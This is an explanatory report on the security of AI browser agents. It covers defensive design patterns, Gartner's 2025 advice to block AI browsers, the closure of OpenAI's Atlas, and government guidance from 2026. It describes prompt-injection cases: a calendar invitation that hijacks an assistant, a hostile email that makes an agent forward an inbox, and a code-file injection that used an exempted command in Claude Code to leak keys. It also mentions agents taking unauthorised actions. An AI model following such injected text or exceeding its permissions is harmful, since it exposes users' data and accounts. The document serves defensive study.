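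Detectors could catch some of the attacks that models fall for, but they also flag harmless pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Of the 16 models tested, even the frontier ones raised a substantial number of false alarms. A smaller, specialised detector was faster, cheaper and more accurate overall. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because most pages are harmless. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

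Companies are hard to compare because they publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's May 2026 card with what its rivals had published. Anthropic had tested four settings, including browsing, and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks delivered through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The case that success rates can be very low therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's tests of its own products, although Gray Swan provided some of the benchmarks.

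### Can a system be secure when its LLM is not?

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that attackers can fool the LLM and ask what a system can still guarantee. Their principle is that once an LLM has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. David C's rule for lowering an LLM's privileges has the same aim. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs:

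- **Action selector.** The LLM chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot can link to someone's last order, but nothing in the order can affect what the chatbot does next.
- **Plan, then execute.** The LLM lists the tools it will use before it reads any outside text. That text can change what goes into a step but cannot add one.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate LLM without tools reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself counted as an invoice, but no more.
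- **Dual LLM.** One LLM has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools. The first refers to the second's findings only by a placeholder, such as a name for "the address in this email". Ordinary software fills in the real value when it runs the command.
- **Code, then execute.** The LLM writes a complete program for the task before any outside text arrives.
- **Context minimisation.** The software deletes the user's prompt before the LLM writes its reply, so that an injection in the prompt cannot shape the reply.

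For the fifth design, they point to the framework in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, and an attacker has put an injection in a calendar invitation.

1. The LLM sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has a second LLM format the entries and emails the result to John Doe.
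2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the calendar, including the attacker's invitation.
3. The second LLM formats the entries. It may follow the attacker's instructions, but it has no tools and can only return text.
4. The program emails that text to John Doe, because the first LLM fixed the address before anyone read the invitation.

The attacker cannot change the recipient, open the inbox or add another action, however persuasive the invitation is. This guarantee comes from the order of the steps and the code that runs them, and it does not cover the content of the email. The attacker could still invent a meeting or insert a phishing link, and John Doe would receive it from a colleague he trusts. An injection in the employee's own request would also get through, because the first LLM reads that request before it writes the program.

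So the claim that no system built on an LLM can be secure is too broad. But these designs are less flexible. A program written in advance cannot handle "read Bob's email and do what he asks", because the actions depend on text that the first LLM must not see.

Browsing often has the same difficulty, because an agent usually has to read a page before it can decide where to click, and untrusted text on the page can influence that decision. For some jobs, a developer can limit the actions available to the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the dual-LLM and code-writing designs to a booking assistant. If such an assistant could only make bookings within preset dates and a price limit, a dishonest hotel might trick it into choosing the wrong room but could not make it forward the employee's email. An agent told to research a topic and follow whatever links look useful has no such limits.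 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while they depend on current LLMs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why ordinary permissions do not solve prompt injection. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. A browser agent gets a new task with each request, often a vague one, and may need further instructions from the pages it visits. A person or program must turn each request into exact rules about which sites, accounts and data the agent may use. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check that these rules match what the user meant.

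Deterministic safeguards can also fail because of mistakes in their rules. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before it ran many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. The company had mistakenly exempted one network command, and an injection hidden in a code file could use it to leak passwords and keys from a developer's machine. Anthropic could correct the list of exempt commands, which is much easier than making a model immune to prompt injection.

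A browser can instead ask the user to approve each risky step, and OpenAI designed its agent to do this before making purchases or sending emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. OpenAI also advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task required a login. Like blocking email, keeping the agent logged out protects the accounts but prevents it from doing tasks that need them.

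## Should organisations block AI browsers, and what became of the advice?

Blocking AI browsers was reasonable advice for most companies in December 2025. The products were months old, companies had few ways to control them, and the worst outcomes were hard to undo. By the autumn of 2026, banning browsers by name achieved much less, because OpenAI had closed Atlas and moved its agent into other software.

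### The case for a temporary block

A company that blocks AI browsers can lift the block at any time, but it cannot recall data that has reached an outside server. Waiting six months may mean losing time the browsers would have saved its staff, but a payroll leak would be worse.

Companies also had trouble seeing what the browsers did. Hurley (2025), in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy*, quotes Jason Rebholz, chief executive of Evoke Security, who said security leaders had "almost no visibility" into how people used them. Companies were left to either allow the browsers or forbid them. Rebholz sells protection for AI agents, but OpenAI's own documentation supports him. OpenAI described the business version of Atlas as "early access" and recommended caution with regulated, confidential or production data. Controls that a company had set elsewhere in its ChatGPT workspace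 did not automatically apply to Atlas. Perplexity offered companies more control over Comet, including central management of uploads and downloads.

Opera, which makes an AI browser called Neon, told Hurley that AI browsers use the same technology as ordinary ones, so companies can secure them in the same way. Its head of security argued that a barrier that stops a human user also stops an agent. This is true of a blocked website, but the webmail attack described earlier involved no such barrier, because a rule that lets the employee forward messages also lets the hijacked agent forward them.

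### What the critics said

Javvad Malik objected in Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He works for KnowBe4, which sells the kind of security training that Gartner feared agents would complete for employees. He wanted companies to assess the AI service behind each browser and adopt the acceptable ones gradually.

Evidence suggests that some employees get around bans. In a Gartner survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control*. But the figure includes organisations that only suspected such use, and it does not show how many more employees would have used the tools without a ban. Gartner had also proposed a temporary block for most companies, so Malik's point applies mainly to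 the cautious organisations that Gartner said might need a longer block.

Personal devices are a harder problem. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, who supported Gartner's advice, told TechNewsWorld that people would try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work. Rebholz proposed allowing access to email, Slack and Teams only from approved, monitored company devices. An attacker could still hijack the browser on an employee's home computer, but that browser would not be logged in to those services.

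Security Boulevard argued that Gartner had blamed the browser for risks that come from the agent and its cloud service. An employee can paste a confidential document into a chatbot from any browser, and an agent outside a browser is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Both points are correct, and the second fits the NCSC's analysis. But a browser agent reads text written by strangers while it can access the employee's accounts and act in them, so blocking it removes an especially exposed agent, even if others remain.

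The commentary instead recommended buying security tools made for AI, and it named six suppliers. One was Protect AI, whose detector failed against most adaptive attacks in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Such tools may catch cruder attacks, but they are a poor reason to give an agent access it would not otherwise have.

Thurrott pointed out that Gartner's definition of an AI browser already covered Microsoft Edge and would soon cover Chrome. A company that followed the advice literally would therefore have to remove the browsers its staff depend on. But administrators can manage Edge and Chrome centrally, so they could keep the browser and switch off its agent. Hurley reported in November 2025 that both let IT staff set rules for which websites people can reach and how they log in, while many of the new browsers left security choices to each user.

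That is a reason to treat Edge and Chrome differently from Atlas, though the controls Hurley described are general. A web filter can block a known phishing site, but it cannot stop an agent from misusing a mail service the employee needs. Before relying on this reply, a company has to confirm that it can turn off the sidebar and the agent in the version it runs.

Will Tran of Spin.AI and Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo both doubted that customers could assess the AI service behind a browser, as Gartner required. Verghese added that the terms of service may change after the assessment. Their objection strengthens the case for blocking, because a company that cannot complete the assessment has no grounds for an exception.

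OpenAI said that Atlas did not use business customers' content to train its models, but that promise does not cover how the agent will respond to a hostile page. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, told TechNewsWorld that even a company that trusts its supplier should limit the sites the browser can reach, control what data leaves and scan downloads. Security vendors took both sides of this argument, so discounting their views for self-interest does not favour either side.

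### How far the browsers had spread

The figure that 27.7% of organisations had an Atlas user comes from Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking corporate data. Its *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025) covers Atlas's first week, 21 to 27 October 2025, and counts every company where at least one employee had downloaded the browser. Only 1.7% of corporate Macs had Atlas, which did not yet run on Windows. New downloads fell from 7 per 1,000 Macs on the first day to 1.3 on the last.

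The two percentages are compatible. If each Mac had an independent 1.7% chance of having Atlas, a company with 100 Macs would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰) of having at least one copy. The 27.7% therefore shows that Atlas had reached many companies, but not that many people in them used it.

Cyberhaven's press release describes the data as usage patterns "covering millions of users" but doesn't give the number of companies. It gives the share as 24% in the headline and 27.7% in the text. Cyberhaven's later *AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) used a different sample, of 222 companies with hundreds of thousands of employees, which gives some idea of the firm's reach. Companies that pay to monitor their data may also differ from others in how they treat new software.

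The often-repeated figures for individual industries probably show the share of companies with at least one download, although Cyberhaven labels them as shares of users. Its label would mean that 67% of users in technology had downloaded Atlas, which is hardly possible if only 1.7% of Macs had it. Cyberhaven also says that Atlas had 62 times as many downloads as Comet, but this appears to compare the two browsers' launch weeks. In the week Atlas came out, Comet reached 1.7 downloads per 1,000 machines, about a tenth of the Atlas figure.

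No published survey appears to show how many organisations blocked AI browsers. Rebholz had seen some refuse them or lean that way, but he gave no numbers. Anthony Oren, who runs the IT firm Nero Consulting, however, told Hurley that he encouraged his staff to use Atlas because he feared falling behind without AI. In the closest survey, conducted for Google Cloud, the analyst firm Omdia questioned 400 IT and security professionals in North America and found that 92% of organisations let employees use public generative AI. But a company that allows chatbots can still ban AI browsers.

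### OpenAI closes Atlas and keeps the agent

OpenAI planned to announce on 9 July 2026 that it would close Atlas, and set 9 August as the browser's last day, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. It directed people who wanted an agent to its new ChatGPT desktop app, which can open several tabs, download files and log into accounts. For help inside Chrome, it offered a ChatGPT extension or sidebar. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* reports that the desktop app also included a new agent called ChatGPT Work.

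OpenAI said it made the change to build a more capable browser experience and did not mention Gartner's advice, so the closure is poor evidence that companies' bans had worked. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, described the closure as a change of strategy by a company that still wanted a place in the browser market.

Agents had been spreading outside browsers for months by then. Among Cyberhaven's customers, the number of people using desktop AI apps such as Claude Desktop, ChatGPT Desktop and Microsoft Copilot for work other than coding rose by 43.2% between January and June 2026. Claude Desktop grew fastest, by 1,233%.

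Suppose a company followed Gartner's advice in December by adding Atlas and Comet to a blocklist. In August, an employee could still install the ChatGPT desktop app, log into webmail through it and ask for a summary of the unread messages. An attacker's email among them would then reach an LLM that can act in the mailbox, just as it would have in Atlas. The blocklist would not cover the app, which has a different name and does not present itself as a browser, or the Chrome extension, which runs inside a browser the company allows.

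### What a company can control instead

A company can instead list the programs that may run and block all others. Gartner recommended this approach, called allowlisting, in a paper of 25 May 2026, *Shadow AI Demands Stricter Endpoint Application Control*. An allowlist would have blocked the ChatGPT desktop app on the day it came out, unless someone had approved it. However, someone has to review every program employees need. An allowlist also doesn't block AI functions that a supplier adds to an approved program in an update. Palo Alto Networks' summary of the paper includes these among the forms of "shadow AI", or AI that employees use without the company's approval.

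Extensions need their own allowlist. *State of AI Usage*, from the browser security vendor LayerX, reports that 15% of employees use AI extensions and that 75% of these extensions ask for high or critical permissions. Approving one extension can also make others more dangerous. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026) mentions a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that let rogue extensions trigger actions involving Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar.

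For AI functions built into approved software, the useful control is a switch that turns off the function itself. OpenAI gave administrators a switch that turned off agent mode in both ChatGPT and Atlas, so a company could block it without banning each product by name. But the switch applied only to members of the company's workspace and did not affect employees' personal ChatGPT accounts.

Limiting an agent's logged-in access works whichever program the agent runs in. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers tested seven popular AI browsers and could trick the agents in four into handing over personal data. An agent that can reach only public pages has much less to hand over. TechRepublic advised IT teams replacing Atlas to give agents only the accounts and pages each task requires, and to check which applications the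 new software connects to and when it asks for approval.

Approval is useful for actions such as payments and outgoing email, as long as ordinary code triggers the request. If the LLM triggered it, an attacker who could make the LLM forward the inbox could also make it skip the approval request.

### Governments advise gradual adoption

On 1 May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the UK's NCSC, advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They did not tell organisations to block agents. They recommended giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, and extending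 both as the organisation learns how it behaves. They also suggested that some repetitive tasks need no agent, because an organisation could simplify or abolish them.

In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. The company checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same comparison that David C made in December.

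The NCSC added a stricter test in its own summary that month. It wrote that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If Rebholz was right about how little security teams could see in late 2025, many companies using AI browsers would have failed this test, and the NCSC's advice would have led them to block the browsers, as Gartner recommended.

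On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised or unintended actions. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. The NCSC says they should first decide how much autonomy a task needs, and should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model. Agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Where possible, the sandbox should block all network connections except those on an approved list.

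The NCSC also wanted each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and only the permissions its task requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency counted authenticated sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. A browser agent working in an employee's logged-in accounts conflicts with this advice because it acts under the employee's identity and has whatever access those accounts give. An agent that browses the open web also cannot keep to a short list of approved connections.

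| | Gartner, December 2025 | Six agencies, May 2026 | NCSC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI browsers | AI agents in general | Mainly highly autonomous agents |
| Starting point | Block for now | Adopt in stages | Decide how much autonomy the task needs |
| Permitted use | Low-risk pilots, for companies that accept the risk | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Depends on the risk the organisation accepts |
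| Human control | Users watch the agent and stop it if necessary | People approve high-impact actions | Human oversight of higher-risk uses, with a way to halt the agent at once |

Gartner and the agencies differ less in practice than the words "block" and "adopt" suggest. None of the three would support giving an agent unrestricted use of an inbox full of confidential messages. They differ more over tasks such as comparing prices on public websites without logging in. The agencies' guidance would let an organisation start with such tasks, while Gartner's default was to wait.

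### Has Gartner revised its advice?

Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn or formally replaced the December report, but its later papers put more weight on controlled use. Evgeny Mirolyubov, one of the report's three authors, worked on all the later papers.

The first, dated 11 February 2026, was a guide to secure enterprise browsers, which let a company enforce its security rules inside the browser. Mirolyubov wrote it with Max Taggett and John Watts, who also co-wrote the December report. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* says that about 10% of organisations used such a browser and that Gartner expected 25% to do so by 2028. The forecast concerns secure remote access, so it does not show that Gartner had accepted AI browsers. Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* adds that the guide covers a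 shift towards security features made for AI. Both companies sell products in this market.

The allowlisting described in the May paper makes unapproved AI tools harder to run, which is consistent with the block. A paper of 2 June, *Use the SAFE Framework to Secure AI Agents and Browsers in Endpoints*, came closer to a change of approach. Pluto Security describes the paper's "SAFE Lanes" as four stages that take an AI tool from an isolated sandbox to controlled use in real work. Each stage has its own monitoring and its own limits on identity and data.

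Pluto Security presents the May and June papers as proof that banning AI "is no longer a strategy". That is the vendor's conclusion, and Gartner named the company as a sample provider in both papers. The December report had already allowed for pilots, so the June paper may simply describe in more detail how to move from a block to permitted use. A CISO who still has a block in place could use the four stages to test an agent without opening it to the whole company.
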